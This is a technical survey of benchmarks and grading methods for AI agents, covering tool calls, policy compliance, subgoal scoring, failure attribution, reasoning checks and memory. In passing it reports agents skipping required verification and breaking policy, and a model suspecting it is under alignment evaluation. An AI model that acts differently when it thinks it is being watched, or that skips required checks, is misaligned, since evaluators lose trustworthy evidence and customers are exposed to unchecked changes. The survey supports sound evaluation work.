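BFCL is now in its fourth version, which covers much more than single calls. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) gives the official weights, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes most of the categories.

| Part of the overall score | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 10% | One call, a choice between functions, or several calls at once |
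| Live | 10% | The same, with prompts contributed by users |
| Irrelevance | 10% | Making no call when no function fits |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations with simulated systems that change, some with a function or a parameter missing |
| Web search | 20% | Finding information online |
| Memory | 20% | Storing and retrieving information, with three kinds of storage |

EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation adds that the benchmark tests sensitivity to format, but the weights above already sum to 100 per cent without it.

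Patil and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances remained difficult. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also notes that a model can score almost perfectly on the non-live part and fail the multi-turn conversations. The scores for each part are therefore more informative than the total. For an agent that fills in one form from one request, the first three rows are the most relevant, but they make up only 30 per cent of the score. Some published totals also leave out web search. Counting it as zero caps the score at 80 per cent. *ImproveAnyTask* instead rescales the remaining parts, so its total can't be compared with the official one.

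BFCL's grading also contains errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 200 tasks attempted by one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and they disagreed with the benchmark on 40. The multi-turn part compares the state of the simulated system with a reference, so it has the same weaknesses as other final-state checks. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, the benchmark marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the states did not match. In some of those 20 runs the agent had omitted a required action, but in others the mismatch was in punctuation or a field unrelated to the request. When a multi-turn score is low, evaluators should read the transcripts before trying to improve the agent.

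### What TRAJECT-Bench measures

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the sequence of calls and the final answer separately. It has 5,670 queries and 1,228 working tools from ten areas such as travel, finance and music. Some queries need several independent calls, which the benchmark treats as an unordered set. Others need a chain in which each call uses the result of an earlier one. Most of the independent-call tasks have a simple version that spells out what to do and a hard version that only implies it. For instance, a hard version asks for "hotels with a good record" instead of saying to sort the hotels by review score.

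*Exact match* is the share of queries on which the agent's tool names exactly match the reference. *Inclusion* is the share of reference tools that the agent called, or recall by name. *Tool usage* compares the arguments. A language model grades the final answer against a reference answer. For cases with no reference sequence of calls, it also grades how well the agent's sequence would satisfy the request.

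The 2025 models that He and colleagues tested scored much lower when queries were worded indirectly. Claude 4's exact match fell from 84.6 per cent on simple queries to 44.5 per cent on hard ones. On the hard queries, Claude 3.7 called 55.4 per cent of the required tools but got the whole set right on only 13.5 per cent of queries, so it usually found part of the solution. The common errors were confusing similar tools (searching Spotify instead of YouTube Music), ignoring a tool's parameters when choosing it, making redundant calls, and misreading what the user wanted.

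Exact match also fell as tasks needed more tools, most steeply between three and five. Some of that decline would occur even if each call were no harder in longer tasks. An agent that gets each call right 90 per cent of the time, independently, will get every call right in 73 per cent of three-call tasks, 59 per cent of five-call tasks and 35 per cent of ten-call tasks. To find out whether individual calls are harder in long tasks, an evaluator should compare the results with a baseline calculated this way.

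A poor score may come from the scaffold, the software that runs the model. When an agent has too many tools to fit in its prompt, the scaffold often picks a short list by comparing the text of the request with the tools' descriptions. On hard queries, this search found less than 60 per cent of the tools the agent needed. With Claude 4, exact match was 3.1 per cent when the agent received one list at the start and 47.2 per cent when the scaffold searched again before every step. The transcript should therefore record the tools the agent was offered as well as those it called.

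The benchmark by He and colleagues could use exact match only because they had first removed duplicate tools, leaving one for each function. Few companies have a set of tools with so little overlap. Even in this benchmark, GPT-5 mini answered 38 per cent of hard queries correctly but matched the reference tools on only 15.5 per cent, so it must often have reached a right answer with a different set of calls.

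### Correct outcomes without the required checks

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change data correctly without looking up the facts that would justify the change. In one of its τ²-bench cases, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and mentions making it that morning. If that is true, the 24-hour rule allows the cancellation, so an agent that cancels without checking the booking time still passes the final-state check. The same agent would also cancel for a customer who lied about the date.

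To find these runs, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into a short program for each tool that changes data. The program for cancellations, for example, fetches the reservation and checks its age. The researchers ran these programs on finished transcripts. Whenever a program needed information, they searched the transcript for an earlier call that had returned it. Any such call counted, so an agent could learn the booking time from the reservation itself or from a list of all the customer's reservations. If the search found nothing but the final state was correct, the run was a *near-miss*.

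The study ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench. Among all runs with at least one write, including failed runs, the share of near-misses ranged from 8.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-72b to 17.3 per cent for GPT-5-chat. Qwen made writes in 144 of its 200 runs, but only about 78 of the 200 ended in the correct state, so its 12 near-misses were at least 15 per cent of the successful runs that changed something.

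*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual writes and leaves out failed runs, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 8 to 17 per cent. For a ReAct agent, 25.4 per cent of the writes in successful airline runs and 47.6 per cent in successful retail runs lacked at least one read that the policy required. PolicyGuide's own system, which steers the agent through the whole workflow, reduced these to 15.6 and 34.7 per cent.

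The measured near-miss rate also depends on the program that searches the transcripts. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7 per cent. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near-miss but failed to detect many reads that the agents had made, so it reported rates of 17 per cent for one agent and 20 per cent for the other. Agents most often skipped a flight-status lookup, which Rabinovich and colleagues had added because the benchmark's original tools lacked one. A flight search would also have satisfied the rule, but the rate might differ in a system whose tools and policy were designed together.

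*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then to check each transcript against them. The rules cover the content of messages, the order of steps, forbidden transitions between tools, and tool arguments. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect τ²-bench reward, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48, or 83 per cent.

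Most of those runs broke a minor rule that forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule in 128 of its 140 runs. Only 12 runs followed it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have broken it. The 83 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often a run with a correct outcome also contains a serious breach.

AgentPex did find serious breaches, but they were much rarer. OpenAI's o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity 7 times, and the other two models never did. Claude did arithmetic itself 11 times instead of using the calculator its instructions required. AgentPex also deducts points when an agent departs from the plan the tool predicted. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for not fetching the reservations again afterwards. Fetching them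 again may be good practice, but the step came from the predicted plan, and evaluators should count such deductions separately from breaches of written policy.

People checked 13 of the violations that AgentPex flagged for message content and agreed with all of them. They checked only two results that it marked as compliant, too few to estimate how often it misses violations. An AgentPex check costs about two cents per run.

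### Whether to grade the product or the path

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. Its engineers found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated, and they conclude that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. But evaluators who always follow this advice will overlook near-misses, such as when an agent skips an eligibility check but happens to produce the right result.

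Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested both approaches on a simulated refund desk. Like τ²-bench's cancellation tool, its refund tool does not enforce the rules. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted one fault in each. A program with eight rules, on matters such as required checks and authorised amounts, caught all 50 refunds made without the eligibility check and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It missed another fault, in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A stricter rule that required the full sequence of steps caught all 50 of those, again with no false alarms.

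However, the correct runs all followed one script. When a language model drove the agent, the full-sequence rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the eight rules had passed. Some of the 27 may have been real breaches, since the eight rules could not detect an agent that never read the policy. But when a test flags more than half of otherwise acceptable runs, people have to review a lot of transcripts.

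The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund requires calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100, and send a confirmation. It doesn't specify their order, so an agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer would pass. That would be a serious fault for most shops, and a rule requiring verification before the refund would catch it without restricting anything else the agent did.

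An evaluator should enforce the order of tool calls only where the order is itself a requirement. The evaluator can ask the owner of the process whether a run that did the same things in a different order, with the same result, would be unacceptable. An agent usually has to verify identity before changing an account and check eligibility before paying, but it can usually look up a customer's purchase before or after reading the policy. A separate rule is rarely necessary where one call needs the result of another, because an agent that guesses the missing value will usually fail the argument check or get an error.

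Each rule should specify the information the agent must obtain rather than the tool it must use. Rabinovich and colleagues, for example, accepted any call that returned the booking time. The evaluator should then test the rule on several good runs that took different routes. Evaluators can still use precision, recall and the number of repeated calls to find out why an agent is slow or fails, but not to decide whether a run passes.

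Evaluators should report rule breaches beside the success rate, so that readers can see how much of the success depends on luck. Rabinovich and colleagues found that GPT-5-chat reached the correct final state in 52 per cent of all its runs, but in only 43.5 per cent without a near-miss. Excluding near-misses lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 77.1 to 71.1 per cent. All six models lost between 4 and 8.5 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same.

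## Scoring progress and reasoning step by step

One 13-part task for computer-use agents is to prepare a quarterly business review: a spreadsheet with a chart, a report that draws on the spreadsheet, and a presentation that reuses the chart. If graders check only the finished package, an agent that fails at the first part, creating the spreadsheet, gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth, adding an agenda slide, because neither finishes. Rules about tool calls add little here, because most of these agents' calls are clicks and keystrokes.

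A single pass-or-fail score is less informative for longer tasks. An agent that gets each part right 70 per cent of the time, independently, would complete a 13-part task in about one run out of 100. An agent that gets each part right 50 per cent of the time would complete it in about one run out of 8,000. Both would probably score zero on a test with a few dozen such tasks, although the first agent is much closer to being useful.

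### Dividing the task into subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark this task comes from. It runs on virtual Linux desktops, like OSWorld, but scores intermediate steps as well as the final result. Its 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 each. Of the tasks, 117 use applications that other benchmarks neglect, 109 need at least four applications, and 79 run on less familiar versions of Linux or its desktop.

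A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. Each subgoal must contribute to the goal, not overlap with the others, and be something a grader can mark as done or not done. Together, the subgoals must cover the whole goal and form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. The team dropped tasks that had no such sequence. If an agent could reasonably do the parts in any order, a fixed list would have the same problem as exact-sequence matching, and partial credit for the end state would work better.

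Annotators then went through a recorded run of each task and answered four questions about every step:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Does the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Does the step complete it?

The annotators' guidelines use the example of opening a presentation, adding a slide at the end, changing its title and saving the file under a new name. Here is how the rules would apply to part of an invented run:

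| Step | Subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the presentation | Open the file | yes | yes | yes |
| Clicks "New Slide", which adds a slide in the middle | Add a slide at the end | yes | yes | no |
| Drags the new slide to the end | Add a slide at the end | yes | yes | yes |
| Scrolls through the slides to check the order | Add a slide at the end | yes | no | no |
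| Opens an unrelated program | None | no | no | no |

If a step has no target, the other three answers are automatically "no". If the subgoal is infeasible, for example because a required file is missing, the step can't make progress. Checking finished work doesn't count as progress unless the result changes what the agent does next. A careful agent that confirms its file was saved will therefore have a lower share of productive steps than one that never checks, so evaluators should use that share to diagnose problems, not as a score to maximize.

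This labelling takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent between 5 and 20 hours on a task, and the project took more than 5,000 hours to produce 67,264 labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. A reviewer labelled every run before seeing the annotator's answers, and returned the work if the two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of steps. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.987 for the subgoal targeted, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. Agreement was high on all four, probably in part because the guidelines settle many borderline cases in advance.

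### What the subgoals reveal about agents

Fourteen models each attempted the tasks once, and a language model labelled their steps. The table shows nine of these models. The first results column gives the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that human annotators had judged feasible.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps spent per infeasible subgoal |
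|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% | 7.3 | 22.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 5.1 | 20.2 |
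| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

The top five are too close to rank on one run per task, since each score has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Their subgoal scores differ more. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed almost the same share of tasks, but Sol completed many more subgoals. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Sol would have completed about 73 per cent of the subgoals in its failed runs, compared with 41 per cent for Opus 5. That difference matters to a company whose staff can finish what the agent leaves incomplete.

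Several models score lower on OSWorld-Pro than on the original OSWorld. Opus 5 scores 75.7 per cent instead of 83.4, and MiniMax M3 scores 28.9 instead of 75.2. Its tasks are longer and use more applications, so the drop is not evidence that scoring by subgoal is stricter.

The step labels can also help identify what to fix. MiniMax M3's keyboard actions made progress 78 per cent of the time, but its clicks did so only 39 per cent of the time, often because they missed the intended button. Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one run, so a final-state check would have passed the run, but the step labels showed that it also spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions.

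### How well a model can label the steps

These results depend on the model that did the labelling. Wang and colleagues first tried asking a judge about every subgoal at every step, which could take thousands of calls per run. They then switched to sending the whole run, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests that large. These are Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of price and probably of size.

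The table compares the judges with the human labels using macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. A judge's answer on feasibility counts only if the judge identified the right subgoal, and each later answer depends on the one before in the same way.

| Grader | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Cost for all 305 runs |
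|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | |
| Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | $249.60 |
| Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | $188.99 |
| Terra, maximum reasoning | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | $155.04 |
| Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | $15.45 |
| Luna, no reasoning | 90.4 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | $9.53 |

With maximum reasoning, all three judges came within five percentage points of the human reviewers on completion. Sol got the final status of 94.1 per cent of subgoals right at about 82 cents per run, and Luna got 91.2 per cent right at about 5 cents. The reviewers got 95.6 per cent right. When Wang and colleagues used the labels to calculate the percentage of subgoals completed in each task, Sol was off by an average of 7 percentage points, Luna by about 10 and the reviewers by 4.

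Larger models did better overall, but with diminishing returns. The average score across the four questions rose from 75.7 for Luna to 80.9 for Terra, which cost ten times as much, and then to only 82.0 for Sol. More reasoning was often better value than a larger model. For example, Terra with maximum reasoning slightly outscored Sol with medium reasoning and cost 22 per cent less.

More reasoning made Sol worse at judging feasibility. People marked 15.3 per cent of steps as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7 per cent without reasoning and 5.1 per cent with maximum reasoning. At the maximum setting, it could therefore have caught at most about a third of the steps that people marked. An option that seems to be missing from a menu might be in an unopened submenu, and Sol tended to judge such steps feasible.

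An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by having people decide once, before any runs, which subgoals the environment makes impossible. Weak judgments of progress are harder to avoid. The click and keyboard figures above rest on Sol's progress labels, so a large gap such as MiniMax M3's is more trustworthy than a difference of a few points. Wang and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on the runs that people had labelled, not on the 14 models' runs, so a team using the judge on a new agent should check a sample by hand.

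### Finding the step that caused the failure

Subgoal labels show where a run stopped making progress, but the mistake a developer needs to know about may have come much earlier. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent filling in a reimbursement form. At step 26 the agent misread an employee's grade as A instead of B. As a result, it applied the full allowance instead of 80 per cent at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83.

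Researchers call the search for this step *failure attribution*. They usually look for the earliest error that led to the failure and that the agent never repaired. *DeFA* (2026) describes a useful test for the decisive step: the agent could have done something correct at that point, and doing so would have turned the failure into a success. In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. The decisive step is 16, where a second agent compares the rankings wrongly, and the wrong count appears in the answer at step 19.

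DeFA uses a language model to simulate the correction. If the environment can be reset, an evaluator could instead make the correction and run the agent from that point several times. This would give stronger evidence but cost more to run.

Studies differ slightly in how they define the step responsible for a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure, from the origin, where the run first deviated in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step, so annotators need to know which one to mark.

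Later steps tend to get blamed for an earlier mistake because they inherit it and often look worse. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this downstream contamination. In systems where agents pass work to each other, one common case is an agent that simply carries out an instruction already containing the error. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigns the blame to the instruction in that case.

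The strictest measure is *step accuracy*, the share of failed runs in which a method names exactly the right step. *Agent accuracy* requires only the right agent, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Some studies also count near misses as correct. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for example, accepts any prediction within a fixed number of steps of the right one.

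Even strong models do poorly when asked to read a whole transcript and name the faulty step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) improves on this by working backwards from the final answer. A program follows assignments from one agent to another, and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur between steps. It then gives the model the linked steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. RCTA, a method from Zhang and colleagues, picks out suspicious steps and then compares them with earlier instructions.

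| Failed runs | Method | Model | Exact step found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs, about 22 steps each | Read the whole transcript | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When | CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| LongRCA, 1,140 runs, about 156 steps each | CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| LongRCA | RCTA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
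| LongRCA, sample of 200 runs | Read the whole transcript | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 runs | RCTA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LongRCA, sample of 200 runs | RCTA | Kimi K3 | 31.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

The Who&When scores come mostly from short runs. On the benchmark's 58 longer runs, which average about 52 steps, Sonnet 5.5 found the right step 3.4 per cent of the time by reading the whole transcript and 32.8 per cent with CoLFA. Who&When and LongRCA differ in more than run length, since the methods received the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA.

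People find this difficult too. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in only 40.3 per cent of pairs, and in 38.1 per cent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, so the final labels should be better than the agreement rate implies. Even so, it is more realistic to compare the models' scores with 40 per cent than with 100 per cent.

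High accuracy on artificial errors is a poor guide to accuracy on natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found 88.5 per cent of the errors researchers had inserted into runs, but only 27.1 per cent of natural errors in another benchmark. It still found 86.8 per cent of the inserted errors when the content words were hidden, so it may have been detecting traces of the insertion. On agent software it had not seen in training, it found 49.0 per cent of the inserted errors, slightly less than the 49.4 per cent that always choosing the last step would have found.

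A model can explain a failure convincingly and still pick the wrong step. Zhao and colleagues tested how well five models diagnosed 270 failed runs in which agents worked from images. The best overall set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol with software for searching the record, scored 75.7 out of 100 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence, but only 39.3 for locating the error. The location score measures how far the predicted range of steps overlaps the correct one. The transcripts largely supported the causal links it described (84.9), but the events in its account rarely matched those the annotators had identified (15.0).

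Automated attribution is therefore better at suggesting where a person should look than at counting causes of failure. In *FALAT* (2026), the best accuracy at finding the exact step in the longer Who&When runs was 29.1 per cent, but accuracy rose to as much as 53.4 per cent when answers within five steps either way were accepted. A reviewer can read that 11-step window quickly, but needs to know that the fault will often be outside it.

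### What the written reasoning can show

When an agent writes down its reasoning, an evaluator can compare it with the rest of the transcript. The simplest test is whether its factual claims match the tool results. If an agent says that a reservation was made ten hours ago and the record shows it was made three days ago, the claim is wrong whatever the agent does next. A grader can list such claims, check each against the result it relies on, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Zhao and colleagues score evidence similarly, checking whether a cited item exists, whether the citation reports it accurately, and whether it supports the diagnosis. For computer-use agents, the grader also needs the screenshots, because an agent that misreads a grade of B as an A will reason consistently from the wrong grade.

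A second test is whether the conclusion follows from what the agent observed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to agents that investigate what the parts of small neural networks do. Each agent records its observations, proposes a hypothesis, plans an experiment and runs it. One agent earned the full 2 points for concluding that a part detects the letter x after seeing it respond differently to x than to other letters. Another saw only that a part was strongly active everywhere, but concluded that it combines information from earlier words. It earned 1 point because the observation didn't support such a specific conclusion.

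Three commercial models averaged 1.94 on this scale, and a smaller open model, Qwen-3-Coder, averaged 1.41. One researcher rated 17 parts per model. A well-supported hypothesis can still be wrong, so this score does not measure whether the answer is correct.

The grader can also compare the plan with the next action. An agent that writes "I will check the booking date first" and then cancels the reservation has not followed its plan. This may be a fault, or a tool result that arrived after the plan may have made the check unnecessary, so the grader should look at any such results.

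None of these tests shows how the agent reached its decision. A model can use information that it does not mention, as the agent did with Mia Li's baggage allowance, and it could also give a reason that had little effect on what it did. An evaluator can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If an agent says it refused Raj Sanchez's cancellation because he booked more than 24 hours ago, the evaluator can rerun the task several times with a booking made an hour ago. If the agent still refuses in most of the reruns, the booking date probably did not determine its refusal.

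Written reasoning is most useful when it reveals a problem, as when GPT-5.2's reasoning gave OpenAI evidence that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated. If an agent writes that it will skip a required check, the evaluator has good reason to inspect the run. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. The agent may also be behaving well because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

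The quality of a plan is harder to judge than the accuracy of a claim. Khan and colleagues had people and language models rate whether each planned experiment would test the agent's hypothesis. On 110 plans, kappa between the model and human ratings was only 0.48, compared with 0.75 for the agents' descriptions of individual parts and 0.86 for their accounts of what the whole network did. The two human raters agreed with each other no better on the plans (kappa 0.46), so the model judge was not the only source of disagreement.

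One of the plans shows why. The agent believed that part of the network calculated a running fraction by reading particular information from earlier positions. It planned to disable that part and see whether the network's answers got worse. Worse answers would show that the part matters, but not that it works as the agent described. The plan got partial credit, but another rater might have scored it higher or lower. Narrower questions may help, such as whether the plan names a result that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

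Khan and colleagues left plan quality out of their benchmark's official scores. Plan quality was more reliable for roughly comparing models, since the judges' average ratings ranked the four models in the same order as the human ratings did, although the two sets of ratings covered different samples.

A good plan is also of little use if the agent cannot carry it out. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans in the study, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, and it left more hypotheses unresolved than the other two commercial models. On 31 tasks, Claude Code, which chose its own approach, identified the network's overall task as often as the researchers' structured agent did. However, it ran an experiment that could test its explanation in only 15 of them, and in 4 it never loaded the network. An evaluator can detect such failures from the tool calls, without judging a plan or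 trusting the agent's account of its reasoning.

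## Scoring memory

Many agents need information from an earlier run. Suppose a shop's support agent agrees to give a customer a partial refund of $18 for a scratched table, raises it to $25 at her request a week later, and is asked to pay it in a third run. That run starts with an empty conversation, so the agent can pay the right amount only if a memory system has kept it. The system might store full transcripts, a summary, searchable records or a table of facts. A final-state check shows whether the customer got $25. If she didn't, the check doesn't show whether the memory system lost the amount, kept the old one or failed to retrieve the new one, or whether the agent saw the right amount and ignored it.

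### Four stages and a measure for each

*WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into four stages: writing memories, keeping them current, retrieving them and using them. Each stage can fail while the others work, so each needs its own measure.

| Stage | How it could fail for the refund | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The amount never enters memory, or a wrong amount does | *Coverage*: required facts stored / required facts. *False-memory rate*: stored records that the transcript does not support / stored records |
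| Keeping current | $18 stays in memory beside $25 | *Update rate*: changed facts for which memory holds the new value and not the old one / changed facts |
| Retrieving | A search returns the customer's address but not the amount | *Precision*: needed records returned / records returned. *Recall*: needed records returned / records needed |
| Using | The agent sees $25 and refunds something else | *Ignore rate*: runs in which the agent had the right fact and did not act on it / runs in which it had the right fact |

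Losses at the four stages compound, so an evaluator also needs measures that cover the whole chain. *Memory gain* is the success rate with memory minus the success rate without it on the same tasks. Evaluators should report accuracy on facts that have changed separately, because a system can do well on stable facts and badly on changed ones. *Abstention* is the percentage of questions the agent declines to answer, among those whose answer is not in the history. An agent that declines every question would score 100 per cent, so evaluators should report abstention alongside accuracy on questions whose answer is in the history.

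An evaluation should also count false answers separately from missing ones. When Liu and colleagues gave models the full history, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus both answered about 51 per cent of questions correctly, but Gemini gave false answers to 24 per cent and Qwen to 17 per cent. A shop that loses more from a wrong refund than from an extra question would prefer Qwen.

To compute the stage measures, someone must write down what the memory should contain. WorldMemArena has 461 tasks, each spread over about 18 sessions. For each session, its annotations list the facts worth keeping, the facts that have changed and some misleading details. They also list the facts needed to answer each question. The evaluator must also be able to inspect the memory. Liu and colleagues could not inspect the memory of agents that organise their own notes, so for those agents they scored only the answers.

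Among the ten memory systems that could be inspected, all running on the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, the amount a system stored was almost uncorrelated with how well it answered. A-Mem stored 53 per cent of the required facts and answered 55 per cent of questions correctly, while AUGUSTUS stored 85 per cent and answered 42 per cent. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation with correct answers is 0.01 for the share of required facts stored and 0.87 for the share of evidence retrieved.

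Every system was weak at updates, scoring between 53 and 59 per cent. A plain retrieval store scored highest, even though this type of memory normally only adds records. The language model that judged the updates may therefore have been lenient about old values that remained.

### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval leave out

The best-known memory tests ask questions about long conversations. LoCoMo, from 2024, uses conversations held over many sessions to test question answering, event summarization, and dialogue that includes images. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The questions test whether a system can extract a fact, combine facts from several sessions, reason about time, handle facts that have changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

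Both tests score what a system says about the past. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) points out that a working agent must instead use a remembered fact to choose the right tool call, such as a refund for the agreed amount. According to Liu and colleagues, neither test checks what the system wrote to memory, so a wrong answer could come from any stage. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory for agents that also handle images, found that few benchmarks expose all four stages.

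Agent transcripts also differ from conversations. They are full of tables, code, error messages and structured data, and one action often determines what is possible later. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested memory of such transcripts. People wrote 12 questions about each recorded run, 2,496 in all, covering web browsing, programming, database queries, games and other work. For example, a question might be about what had to be true before an action could succeed.

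Most memory systems did worse on AMA-Bench than giving the model the whole transcript. Qwen3-32B answered 52 per cent of questions correctly with the full transcript, 21 per cent with Mem0, a popular memory product, and 46 per cent with the best existing memory system. Only Zhao and colleagues' own system did better than the full transcript, at 57 per cent. They attribute the other systems' lower scores to compression methods designed for chat, which contains a lot of padding. A transcript of tool calls contains much less padding, so a summary is more likely to drop something that matters.

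### MemoryArena and its misreported scores

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory through 701 tasks, each with several steps that run separately, where later steps depend on earlier ones. In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a soundbar, then a wall mount. Under the rules for the last step, a compact soundbar needs an articulating mount, not a low-profile one. An agent with its full history remembered buying a compact soundbar and chose correctly. An agent that relied on keyword search did not retrieve the soundbar record and bought a low-profile mount.

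The benchmark reports the share of tasks completed and the share of steps completed. Across 13 set-ups, the average share of tasks completed ranged from 9 to 20 per cent. That average gives the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 group-travel tasks, and no set-up completed a measurable share of the travel tasks. If every task counted equally, the top set-up would score about 10 per cent instead of 20.

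In MemoryArena's main results, models that read their whole history completed 9 to 19 per cent of tasks on average, and dedicated memory systems completed 12 to 14 per cent. Secondary accounts give much higher figures. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that completion on MemoryArena fell from over 80 per cent of tasks to about 45 per cent when a model that simply reads its whole history replaced a memory system, but the main results show no such drop.

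A claim that systems near LoCoMo's ceiling fall to 40 to 60 per cent on MemoryArena does not match those results either. It may come from the shopping tasks, where agents using the three types of memory completed between 41 and 64 per cent of the *steps* on average. MemoryArena does say that agents close to the ceiling on LoCoMo perform poorly on its benchmark, but its results table has no LoCoMo scores, so a drop can't be calculated from it.

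Low MemoryArena scores also only partly reflect poor memory. When an agent received the correct result of every earlier step and a short description of how to do the work, its success rate rose from 26 to 42 per cent on mathematics tasks, but only from 6 to 11 per cent on web search, from 0 to 5 per cent on travel and from 1 to less than 3 per cent on shopping. Most of these tasks were too hard for the agent even with nearly perfect memory.

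A benchmark that is too hard for the agent cannot be used to rank memory systems. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave credit for each requirement met. Every memory method scored between 2.6 and 4.0 per cent. Before comparing memory systems, an evaluator should therefore confirm that the agent can do the tasks when the needed facts are in its prompt.

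### How MERIT tests whether memory changes what an agent does

Mishra and Mishra's benchmark, MERIT, comes closest to measuring the effect of memory alone. Its tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in series of four to six runs. A test works like this:

1. In an early run, the user states a fact, such as an agreed refund amount, and tells the agent not to act on it yet.
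2. In the hardest tasks, the user changes the fact in a later run.
3. In the test run, the user asks for something that requires the fact, such as paying the agreed refund, without repeating it.
4. A leak check, carried out when the tasks are generated, confirms that the fact appears in neither the test run's inputs nor the starting database. No two facts in a series may have the same value, so the agent can't pick up the right number from somewhere else.
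5. The agent passes only if the database did not meet the goal when the test run began and does meet it at the end.

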